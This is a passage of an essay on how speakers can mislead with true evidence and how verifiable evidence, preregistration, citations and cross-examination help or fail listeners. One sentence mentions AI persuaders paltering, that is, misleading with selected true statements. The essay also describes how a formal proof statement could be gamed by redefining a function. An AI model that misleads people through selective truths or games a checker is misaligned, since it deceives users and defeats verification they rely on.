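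Listeners understood that speakers hid 1s, but they underestimated how often speakers reported 2s and 3s. They therefore overestimated how often silence concealed a middling number. In one group, listeners believed that speakers had reported 28% of the 2s, but speakers had actually reported 43%. Raising the stakes tenfold did not reduce listeners' losses. Many people who shrewdly hid low numbers as speakers were naive as listeners.

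Feedback did help. The 90 participants who learned the true number after every round guessed 1.9 on average after silence, and by the last 15 rounds they had almost stopped guessing too high. Some participants saw statistics after the 45 rounds on how often speakers had reported each number, but these made no significant difference. In the version published in 2021, Jin and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion about naive listeners to settings without repeated feedback. Such settings are still common in ordinary life. A diner, for example, seldom finds out how clean the kitchen was.

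Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested whether silence looks more suspicious next to a disclosure. They gave some speakers one secret number and others two, and speakers could report or hide each number. Speakers with one number disclosed 16.5% of their 1s and 2s, while speakers with two disclosed 33.4%. Those with two expected listeners to be warier of whatever they left out. But in both cases listeners guessed close to 3 after silence, the average of all the numbers, as if silence carried no information. The extra disclosure rested on a mistaken fear, and speakers might well disclose less if they learned how trusting their listeners were.

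### What a speaker gains by setting the rules

None of these experiments shows how much verifiability itself contributes, because all of them used evidence that speakers could not fake. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) compared messages that speakers could fake with messages they could not, using the same game and 384 students. A computer draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The listener wins $2 for naming its colour, and the speaker wins $2 if the listener says red. Before seeing the ball, the speaker publicly announces a rule for what to report about each colour. After seeing it, the speaker may secretly change the report.

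The researchers made the announced rule binding 20%, 80% or 100% of the time. They also varied whether speakers' messages were verifiable. When messages were unverifiable, speakers could report either colour, whatever the ball's true colour. When messages were verifiable, they could only report the true colour or stay silent. The table shows the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational listener would make. A correlation of 1 means the speaker revealed everything, and 0 means the speaker revealed nothing.

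| | Rule binds 20% of the time | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable, predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Unverifiable, predicted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

When the announced rule rarely bound the speaker, verifiable messages conveyed almost full information, while unverifiable ones conveyed none. Actual listeners' guesses were also much closer to the truth when messages were verifiable. With a fully binding rule, the correlation between their guesses and the truth was 0.68 for verifiable messages and 0.22 for unverifiable ones.

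Binding speakers to an announced rule made them more informative when they could lie, but less informative when they could not. A speaker with verifiable evidence and no binding rule will always show a red ball, so the listener can infer from silence that the ball is blue. A speaker who can commit in advance does better with a rule of staying silent about every red ball and half the blue ones. The speaker is then silent on the third of draws that are red and on another third that are blue, so the ball is equally likely to be either color. The listener may as well guess red, and the speaker wins two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, without lying or breaking the rule.

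Real speakers revealed more than predicted. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the difference to "commitment blind" speakers, who chose their rule as if they had no power to commit. The observed 0.77 therefore depends partly on speakers' mistakes, and a more calculating speaker could lower it towards the predicted 0.50.

A speaker can get the same benefit by choosing what to find out. Suppose a third of a company's drugs work and a regulator approves any drug that is at least 50% likely to work. A perfect test would win approval for a third of the drugs. A less accurate test that passes every good drug and half the bad ones would win approval for two-thirds, and the company could report each result honestly. In Escudé's model, where the listener cannot observe the research, the speaker influences the listener only by choosing what not to learn, never by deceiving them about the findings.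 The listener does best in that model when only conclusive evidence can be verified. Inconclusive tests then don't help the company, so it loses nothing by finding out the truth.

### Choosing among many true items

When someone hides a bad result, a listener might notice the gap. A speaker with plenty of evidence can avoid leaving a noticeable gap by presenting only the evidence that looks good, since some of it is bound to. AI persuaders do this when they palter (mislead with true statements), as does a brochure that quotes only happy customers.

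Suppose a piece of evidence, or signal, is favourable 70% of the time if a claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. The speaker has N independent signals and may show one. A speaker with at least one favourable signal shows it, so its likelihood ratio depends on the chance of having at least one:

likelihood ratio = (1 − 0.3^N) ÷ (1 − 0.7^N)

With one signal, this ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. With ten signals, it is 0.99999 ÷ 0.972, or about 1.03. The table shows what a listener who starts at 50% and knows N should believe. The last column shows the resulting truth advantage.

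| Signals available (N) | Likelihood ratio of one favourable signal | Belief after seeing it | Belief after seeing none | Truth advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 70% | 30% | 16 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 60% | 7% | 17 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 51% | 0.02% | 1.4 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 50% | close to 0% | 0.0 |

Giving the speaker more evidence can help the listener a little at first. A speaker who can't find one good signal among three is probably defending a false claim, and about a third of false claims lead to this failure. With ten signals, the failure would be almost conclusive, but fewer than 3% of false claims lead to it.

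A listener who overlooks selection and treats the best of ten signals as an ordinary one is much worse off. Their belief in false claims averages 69%, almost the same as their belief in true ones.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, ran a game of this kind with 414 students. An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow, and it contains balls marked A to D. In a red urn, 45% of the balls are As and 10% are Ds, and in a yellow urn these figures are reversed. The speaker sees the urn's colour and N balls from it, and may show the listener up to K of them. The listener then states the probability that the urn is red. The speaker earns more when this number is high, and the listener earns more when it is accurate. K was 1 or 3, N was either the same as K or was 10 or 50, and everyone knew both numbers.

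When speakers had only as many balls as they were allowed to show, they showed about two-thirds of them and hid the bad ones. When they had 10 or 50 to choose from, they showed at least 95% of the number allowed. A law requiring them to show the full number would then have changed almost nothing, because they were already showing nearly that many favorable balls.

Listeners made some allowance for this. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average when the speaker had one ball, and at 64% when the speaker had 50. If every speaker showed the best ball available, the correct answer with 50 balls would be about 50%, since almost any set that large includes an A.

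Some of the remaining trust was justified, because not every speaker always showed their best balls. In the group that could show 3 balls out of 50, 17% of speakers showed their best when the urn was red but often showed poor ones when it was yellow, apparently because they disliked misleading people. They earned less for it, about 51 points a round compared with 65 for speakers who always showed their best. Because of them, speakers as a whole revealed more than theory predicts. Even allowing for how speakers actually behaved, listeners who saw one ball out of 50 guessed about 10 points too high. Farina and colleagues found errors of similar size when listeners responded to silence, but selection did more harm overall because it was far more common.

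Outside the laboratory, listeners rarely know N. A newspaper reader can count the examples in an article but not the ones the journalist left out. Even someone who understands the arithmetic above cannot apply it without N, so ordinary readers may make larger errors than these students did.

Asking for more evidence should help. When speakers had ten balls, the correlation between the urn's colour and the listener's estimate was 0.26 if they could show one ball and 0.62 if they could show three. But it was only 0.15 when they could show three out of 50, which suggests that the share of the evidence shown matters more than the amount. A regulator could also require a standard summary of all the evidence, like a nutrition label, although somebody would then have to check the summary. Or the listener could choose which items the speaker must show.

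### Committing before the results are known

A speaker can also solve the problem by naming the item in advance. If someone with ten signals promises, before looking at any of them, to show the fourth, the likelihood ratio of a favourable result goes back to 2.3, and the other nine signals no longer matter. This promise requires the speaker to reveal the result whether it is good or bad, unlike the self-serving rules in the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues.

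Scientists face the same temptation as the speakers with 50 balls, because they can usually analyse data in many ways and report whichever analysis gives a positive result. Suppose an analysis finds a real effect 80% of the time and a non-existent one 5% of the time. A positive result from a single analysis then has a likelihood ratio of 16. If a researcher runs 20 independent analyses and reports the best, a non-existent effect produces at least one positive result 64% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.6.

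Preregistration addresses this by having researchers publish their intended methods before they begin. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the hypotheses and methods before the data exist and agrees to publish the findings whatever they are, as The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* explains. In 2013, *Cortex* became the first journal to accept such reports, but parapsychologists had a prototype long before mainstream psychology did. According to *Study preregistration*, a follow-up on a later parapsychology registry, the parapsychologists' early reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles.

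In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology articles with registered reports. The first hypothesis in each article was supported in 96% of the 152 ordinary articles and 44% of the 71 registered reports.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the hypotheses psychologists test are true. Registered reports would reach 44% positive results if they gave positive results for 80% of true hypotheses and 8% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. Ordinary articles could reach 96% only by giving positive results for at least 92% of false hypotheses, even if they did so for every true one. Their likelihood ratio would then be at most 1.09, and a reader would learn almost nothing from a positive result in an ordinary article.

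The real difference in evidential value is probably smaller than that. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, such as someone else's surprising finding, and ordinary articles for safer ones. Scheel and colleagues call it plausible that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. Their comparison cannot separate these effects from the choice of hypothesis, because nobody assigned studies to a format at random.

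Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, found a smaller gap in sport and exercise science after matching articles by journal and year. Registered reports supported 54% of their hypotheses and ordinary articles 79%. For first hypotheses alone, the figures were 70% and 86%, and the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The study included only ten registered reports, and hypotheses from the same study tend to succeed or fail together, so the results only modestly support the pattern found in psychology.

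Preregistration without a journal's promise to publish has a weaker record. In a comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, the preregistered ones did not have a lower share of positive results. One likely reason is that researchers can preregister a study and never publish it, or depart from the plan without readers noticing. Journals may also prefer positive findings. A registered report removes the journal's choice and most of the researcher's, and reviewers can object to a test that would favour the hypothesis even if it were false.

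### Proofs that a computer checks

Selecting evidence works because even false claims have some evidence in their favour. But a false statement has no valid mathematical proof, however long its defenders search. In the formula for N signals, the chance of finding a favourable item for a false claim rises from 30% to 97% as N goes from 1 to 10. If the chance is zero for one signal, it stays zero for any N. It can be hard to tell a valid proof from one with a hidden mistake, but computers can now do this.

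On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A person reading one line a second, eight hours a day, would need more than a year and a half to finish it. But the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the first (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,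 2026).

Nobody has to read the whole proof, because Lean breaks it down into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks all 17 million lines by the same fixed rules and accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones. Readers therefore need to trust the kernel but not the author. An AI system can't improve its chances by submitting more faulty proofs, because the kernel rejects each of them. A bug in the kernel could still let a faulty proof through, and a determined cheat might look for one, which is a good reason to use several checkers written by different people.

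Listeners can infer much less from the absence of a proof. They can count a speaker's silence against a claim only if they know that the speaker has the evidence, and mathematicians often believe true things that they cannot prove. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, was true throughout the 167 years in which nobody could prove it.

The kernel also does not check whether a theorem means what its name suggests. In Lean's shared library, Mathlib, the one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns the zeta function an arbitrary value at 1, where it normally has none. For the same reason, dividing by zero gives zero in Lean, as does subtracting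 5 from 3 in the natural numbers. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change its meaning without producing an error.

A dishonest author could exploit this more directly. If a file defined "zeta" as the function that always equals 1, the same one-line statement would be easy to prove, because that function is never zero. The kernel would rightly accept the proof, which would have nothing to do with prime numbers. A reader therefore has to check the statement, the definitions behind it and the proof's axioms, which Lean can list. Mathlib makes this easier by including a proof that its zeta function equals the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1. Another theorem shows that the function is complex differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a mathematician who checks those two short statements knows that the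 proof is about the right function.

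## Naming and showing sources

Few claims outside mathematics come with a proof that a computer can check. Speakers usually offer weaker support. They may cite where a claim comes from, such as a web address or page number. They may show the evidence itself, such as a passage, table or calculation. Or they may disclose who they are and what they stand to gain. People praise all three as transparency, but a speaker can do one without the others. A chatbot can link to a page that doesn't contain the claim, and a newspaper can quote a study accurately without mentioning that a drug company paid for it.

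### What makes a false citation costly

Adding a link takes the same effort whether or not the page supports the claim. A citation can therefore favour truth in only two ways. Either somebody opens the source, finds that it doesn't support the claim and stops believing it, or the speaker expects this to happen and doesn't attach the false citation. A speaker who cares only about personal advantage will hold back if

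chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from the false citation

If a false citation would earn a salesman $100 and the customer has a 10% chance of catching it, being caught must cost the salesman more than $1,000 to deter him. Deterrence also protects people who never check.

The chance that someone catches a false citation grows with the number of readers. If each of 300 readers has an independent 1% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. An answer in a private chat has one reader, so the chance is 1%.

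A chatbot's false citation is often a mistake, and threats do not prevent mistakes. The penalty has to fall on someone who can prevent them, such as a developer who loses customers and therefore trains the model to cite more carefully.

### Trust without checking

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, measured both trust and checking. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address when hovered over. Some people got links from a Google search for the answer's content, while others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions.

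In Ding and colleagues' study, average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random ones raised it by about 0.13, which could be due to chance. Participants hovered over a citation in only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and this counted as checking even if they didn't open the page.

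Readers seem to have told relevant links from random ones, but checking cannot explain most of the gap in trust. The two kinds of link looked identical until the mouse passed over them, and people checked only a tenth of the answers. For those answers alone to produce the gap, finding a random link would have had to lower trust by nearly 3 points, yet checked answers with random links still averaged 7.55. The two groups of readers may instead have differed in how trusting they were.

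People also showed no detectable drop in trust in later answers after checking a link and finding it was random. All the answers came from the same model, and the researchers did not compare true answers with false ones, so the results show how much people trusted the answers, not whether they could tell which were true.

Users of commercial chatbots also rarely check references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had the highest rates of the systems tested, with users hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking on them about 12% of the time. Users were mostly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

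In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, on topics including gun control and vaccine schedules. Reference links made people trust the answers more and more willing to share them, and broken or invented links worked as well as valid ones.

### When sources improve discernment

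In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictitious AI, some of which were wrong. Clickable sources made people rely more on the right answers and less on the wrong ones, whereas explanations made them rely more on both.

The two experiments probably got different results because their tasks differed. Kim and colleagues gave participants a question with a right answer, which opening a link could help them find. Li and Aral asked participants how much they trusted a response, which gave participants little reason to open a link.

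Showing the evidence makes checking easier still. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that open a small window containing the steps and results of the data analysis behind a claim. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, they tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with no explanation or with the program code, which also documented the analysis but was probably harder to follow. These results suggest that the citations help people tell correct claims from incorrect ones, although the two effects came from separate experiments.

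A speaker who shows a passage still chooses which one to show and can leave out the sentence that follows it. The speaker may also invent a passage without being caught, unless a person checks it against the original or software does, as in some experiments on AI debate.

### How often AI citations support the claim

If readers rarely open the links, they depend on the AI system to cite correctly. Auditors test this by retrieving the cited pages and using another AI model to judge whether they support the claim. Two recent audits covered Google's AI Overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used trending searches from March and April 2026, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 health questions asked in September 2026. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents, which search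 the web and write reports with citations. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers answers to unsolved biomedical questions.

| Audit | What it checked | Share supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in AI Overviews | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175 cited health statements in AI Overviews | 57% (95% interval 45–69%) |
| Onweller and colleagues | Reports by 11 leading closed models | 39–77%, depending on the model |
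| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations by three open-weight models | 37% fully, 47% partly |

The first two audits reached different results even on health, where Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of claims. Xu and colleagues used short searches, while the questions in the later audit averaged 44 words and often described a complicated case. The auditors also measured support differently. Xu and colleagues counted vague support as support, but they did not read social media pages. If those pages backed every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them, the overall failure rate would fall from 11% to about 5%.

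Onweller and colleagues' scoring may be too harsh, because their software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark on which research agents scored between 78% and 94%. No single failure rate is therefore worth quoting, but even the favourable audits found enough failures that readers should not rely on a link alone to settle an important question.

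A quick look at a cited source often won't reveal that it doesn't support the claim. For every leading model that Onweller and colleagues tested, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. The researchers also varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make, and the reports that looked more thoroughly researched were less well supported. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links worked and matched the topic as often as before. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better.

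Agnoli and colleagues also asked whether well-supported answers were more accurate. An AI grader scored each answer against criteria written by physicians, and the scores had almost no correlation with the share of statements that the sources supported. Answers without citations scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness and answers with citations scored 39.2%, so on these questions a patient could tell almost nothing about an answer's quality from whether it had citations.

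One possible reason is that the model composes the answer from what it learned in training and finds links to match. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss that fits this explanation. They found that a model's decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

### Links and labels on social media

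More people can check a public post than a private chat. On the social network X, users can attach short Community Notes to posts they consider misleading, and other users vote on whether each note is helpful. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025) analysed 41,128 notes and 2.8 million votes in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*. The odds of a helpful vote were 2.70 times as high for notes that linked to a source, after allowing for the note's wording and features of the original post. If 40% of voters found an unlinked note helpful, about 64% would find a comparable linked one helpful.

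Each note received about 69 votes on average. If 5% of voters opened the link, there would be a 97% chance that at least one person had checked a typical note. That person could vote against it, but one vote in 69 would have little effect. Linking to a highly biased site lowered the odds of a helpful vote by about 7% compared with linking to a site with little bias. But links to scientific papers were also associated with fewer helpful votes, and links to social media posts with more, so voters were not simply rewarding the strongest evidence.

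The study measured how helpful the notes seemed, not whether they were true or whether anyone opened the links. People who add links may also write better notes. The study shows that voters like sources, which is closer to a finding about trust than about the ability to tell true notes from false ones.

Labels on news sites spare readers the work of investigating a source. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, makes a browser extension that puts a green shield beside reliable sites and a red one beside unreliable ones. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which some Americans, chosen at random, were encouraged to install the extension for three to four weeks in 2020. About 95% of them did. Among the 3,337 people who completed both surveys, the labels changed neither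 trust in the media nor belief in true or false statements about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to rule out even small average effects on these measures.

Most participants had little need for the labels. Of the 968 people whose browsing the researchers could track, more than 65% had not visited a single unreliable news site in the weeks before the experiment. The 10% who read the least reliable news seemed to benefit. The average reliability score of the news they read rose by 5.4% during the experiment and 8.6% in the two weeks after it, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

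A label also works only if readers notice it. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, a later experiment on Twitter-style tags for state-run outlets, found no effect on belief in the outlets' false claims, apparently because people rarely noticed the tags. Fact-check labels on the claims themselves did reduce belief. Readers also learn more from a label on a claim than from one on its publisher, since unreliable outlets print some true stories and reliable ones make mistakes.

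### Disclosing what the speaker stands to gain

A reader who gets news through a chatbot may never learn who is behind it. NewsGuard examined 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots and found that 48.2% cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels that would identify these sites, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

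Disclosing an interest can help people judge how much weight to give a source's advice. It does not show whether the advice is right, because a doctor who takes money from a drug company has the same payment to disclose whether or not the drug works. Suppose an unpaid doctor recommends a drug to 80% of the patients it would help and 20% of those it wouldn't, while a paid doctor recommends it to 90% and 60%. The likelihood ratio is 4 for the unpaid doctor's recommendation and 1.5 for the paid doctor's. A patient who thinks the drug has a 50% chance of helping should raise that to 80% if the unpaid doctor recommends it, but only to 60% if the paid doctor does.

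Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can fail because of both the listener and the adviser. Listeners generally did not discount biased advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict. Advisers could become more biased after disclosing it. Some felt morally free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning, and advisers also had a strategic reason to do so if they expected listeners to discount their advice.

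In the invented example, a doctor who has disclosed the payment might recommend the drug to 95% of the patients it would help and 80% of the rest. The ratio of the two rates falls to about 1.2, so a patient's belief should rise only to 54%. A patient who partly allows for the payment and ends up at 75% is 21 points too confident. Without the disclosure, the same patient would have believed the doctor fully and been 20 points too confident. The disclosure has lowered the patient's trust, as the policy intended, without improving their judgement.

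In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied both of the advisers' motives further. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy added reputations to an experiment in which advisers profit if clients overvalue a jar of coins. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Some experiments, however, suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm, according to Cain and Banker's *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020). But Cain and Banker argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A real doctor may sincerely overrate a drug whose maker pays for lectures, so patients have no lie to detect. This is awkward for regulators because, as Loewenstein,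 Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency*, virtually all policies against conflicts of interest include disclosure.

### When false claims can look well sourced

Deterrence depends on the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty, so raising one does little while the other is close to zero. Thousands of careful readers will not deter an anonymous writer who can start again under a new name. A professor who would lose their job for inventing a source has little to fear if the source is supposedly in an archive nobody visits.

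Citations favour true claims most when they are public, point to an exact passage that readers can open, and come from a named author with a reputation to lose. It also helps if someone stands to gain by finding a mistake. Ordinary readers seldom gain from this, but a rival company or a political opponent often does.

Without these conditions, a false claim can look as well sourced as a true one. It is also harder to catch in a long report, because checking 200 citations at two minutes per link takes almost seven hours. Technical language can make a reader feel unqualified to check at all.

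A source can also support a claim and be wrong. Anyone can set up a website, publish a falsehood there and cite it accurately. Such a citation would pass the audits of AI systems, which check only whether the page supports the claim. To find the error, a reader would have to ask how the site's author knows the claim is true, which isn't possible with only a web page.

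## Cross-examination

A listener can ask a speaker who is present how they know something, which a reader can't do with a web page. Questions might hurt liars more than honest people, because an honest witness answers from memory, while a liar has to invent answers that fit what the questioner already knows, without knowing what that is. Each answer also has to be consistent with the earlier ones. Ten answers form 45 pairs, any of which could conflict, but an honest person can keep them consistent with little effort because they all describe the same event.

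Honest people also misremember things, so a mistake does not prove a lie. Suppose a questioner can check every answer, an honest witness gets 95% of answers right, and a liar guesses 70% of them right. If mistakes are independent of each other, a listener who starts at 50% should end with these beliefs that the witness is honest:

| Questions | Honest witness makes no mistake | Liar makes no mistake | Belief after no mistake | Belief after at least one mistake |
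|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| 5 | 77% | 17% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 36% | 0.08% | 99.8% | 39% |

After 20 questions, a perfect record is almost conclusive evidence of honesty, but knowing only that the witness made at least one mistake is weak evidence of lying, because 64% of honest witnesses do too. The listener has to count the mistakes, which would average one for an honest witness and six for a liar. A lawyer who keeps asking questions until the witness makes a mistake, and then talks only about that answer, selects evidence the same way as a speaker who shows the best of 50 balls.

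### Holding evidence back

Suppose a laptop disappears from the third floor of an office on Tuesday evening. The door log shows that Dana, who works on the first floor, used her card to enter the third floor at 7:42. If a detective starts by showing her the log, she will say she went up to borrow a charger, whether or not she took the laptop.

The detective asks instead for an account of her evening. A guilty Dana would rather not mention the third floor, so she says that she worked at her desk and left at about seven. The detective then closes off later excuses by asking whether she visited another floor or lent anyone her card, and she says no to both. The detective mentions the log only after these answers. Any innocent explanation she offers now contradicts something she has already said. If she really had gone up for a charger, she would probably have mentioned it at the start, and the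 log would have supported her.

If 80% of guilty suspects and 10% of innocent ones leave out the visit, a listener who thought Dana was 50% likely to be innocent should lower that to 11% when she leaves it out. If the detective shows the log first, nearly everyone will mention the visit, so the listener will learn almost nothing from her answer.

Psychologists call this technique the strategic use of evidence. The interviewer first lets the suspect give an uninterrupted account (Sandham, 2020, *Improving professional observers' veracity judgments*), because a guilty suspect who hears the evidence first can build a story around it. The interviewer may then reveal the evidence in steps. In an example from the review *Verbal Lie Detection*, the first step is a vague remark that the suspect recently visited a railway station, and the last is video footage of the suspect collecting a package there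 at a stated time. According to *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool*, liars who begin to suspect that such footage exists often change their story, contradicting what they said earlier.

### Wigmore's claim

Lawyers made strong claims for questioning long before psychologists tested it. In a treatise first published in 1904, the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". In the same passage, he admitted that lawyers often misused it and suggested that it might occupy the place torture had held in medieval law. Courts have mostly focused on his praise. The legal scholar Jules Epstein writes that judges at all levels still treat cross-examination as a sufficient test of many kinds of evidence. The US Supreme Court cited Wigmore's phrase in *Watkins v. Sowders* (1981),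 when it relied on cross-examination to expose unreliable identifications of suspects.

Unlike Dana's detective, a cross-examining lawyer wants a particular answer and usually builds it into the question, as in "You never got into the front seat at any stage, did you?" Legal textbooks also recommend jumping between topics so that the witness cannot see where the questions are going.

Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne tested the effect of such questions on children in 2003. *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews that experiment and later ones. Children aged five and six visited a police station and, six weeks later, answered four yes-or-no questions about the visit. Eight months after that, they watched a video of their answers, and an interviewer tried to persuade them to change all four, right or wrong. The script came largely from court transcripts. Typically,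 the interviewer suggested that the child had not really tried on handcuffs and that somebody had told them to say they had.

Of these children, 85% changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They changed right answers as readily as wrong ones, so a change of answer had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Their final accuracy did not differ significantly from chance (50%), even among children who had started with a perfect score. Children aged nine and ten were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but they still changed 43% of their right answers.

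Being interviewed twice could have caused some of this. In a later experiment that Zajac and colleagues describe, some children heard the original questions again instead of being cross-examined. Their accuracy also fell, but cross-examination lowered accuracy several times as much. In another experiment, children's accuracy recovered when someone asked them the plain questions a week after cross-examination, so they had not forgotten what happened.

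Young children may have a sensible reason to change their answers when a question is repeated. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2020) found that four- and five-year-olds were more likely to do so when the questioner knew the facts than when the questioner did not. If adults who know the answer usually repeat a question because the first reply was wrong, the repetition is evidence that it was wrong. In court the repetition misleads the child, because the lawyer repeats the question whether or not the first reply was right.

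### Adult witnesses

Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some students then discussed it with a partner who, unknown to them, had seen a slightly different version, and this made their reports less accurate. Four weeks later, a trainee barrister tried to get every student to change four points. 73% of the students changed at least one, and accuracy fell by 26%. Afterwards, the students who had picked up errors from a partner were no less accurate than the others, so cross-examination had removed the earlier difference in accuracy, although a small difference could have gone unnoticed with so few students.

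Psychologists at the University of Warwick later found a modest advantage for truth. In their first experiment, 151 people watched a picture story about a thief and answered 20 questions about it twice, three to five days apart. The second time, most of the questions were worded as in a cross-examination. Participants changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones. Accuracy still fell, because they had started with more than three times as many right answers as wrong ones.

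A listener can learn a little from whether a witness changes an answer under cross-examination. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the answer should move to 59% if the witness keeps it and to 38% if the witness changes it, a truth advantage of just under 5 points. Part of this small effect may not come from cross-examination, since people in a control group who were asked only simple questions also became less accurate the second time.

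Leading questions did no significant harm in the Warwick experiments, but nobody pressed the witnesses in person and their memories were only days old. Questions containing "not" did more harm. A witness who remembers blue lockers may answer "yes" to "Is it not right that the lockers were blue?" when the answer scored as correct is "no", so an accurate memory is recorded as an error.

People in the Warwick experiments also changed answers more often when they were less confident in them. Confidence was a rough guide to accuracy there, but a witness can become more confident by rehearsing a story, whether or not it is true. In the New Zealand studies, children whose teachers rated them low in self-esteem and assertiveness did especially badly under cross-examination. So a jury that trusts witnesses because they stick to their answers is partly responding to their temperament and preparation.

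### Liars under cross-examination

All these witnesses were trying to tell the truth, but Wigmore's claim is mainly about witnesses who aren't. Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, compared honest and lying witnesses in a study of 149 schoolchildren. Some were coached to report a misdeed they had not seen, some were coached to deny one they had seen, and the rest saw one and were not coached. Most of the coached children lied in the first interview. Cross-examination then got the truth about the misdeed from more of them than repeating the plain questions did, as Wigmore would have predicted. But it also led uncoached children to retract true allegations, and it made children less accurate about neutral events.

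In *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning* (Zajac, Irvine and colleagues, 2016), children aged 6 to 11 played computer games with a parent. Half of the parents coached their child to say that two activities had taken place when they had not. For the other children, both activities had taken place. The 56 children who said in a first interview that both had happened then answered plain questions and were cross-examined. Under cross-examination, liars became more accurate and honest children became less accurate by roughly the same amount, so their answers didn't distinguish the two groups. Plain questions didn't distinguish them either, because most children repeated what they had said before, whether or not it was true.

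Cross-examination makes children less likely to stand by an allegation, whether it is true or false, so a study of only false allegations would make it look successful. Critics found a similar effect in the misinformation games, where players came to doubt true headlines as well as false ones.

Scripted experiments may understate what a good lawyer can do by adapting to a witness's answers. In one study, an interviewer misled 12 children aged three to five about an event, and experienced trial lawyers later questioned them. Many of the children who had formed false beliefs became accurate under cross-examination, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

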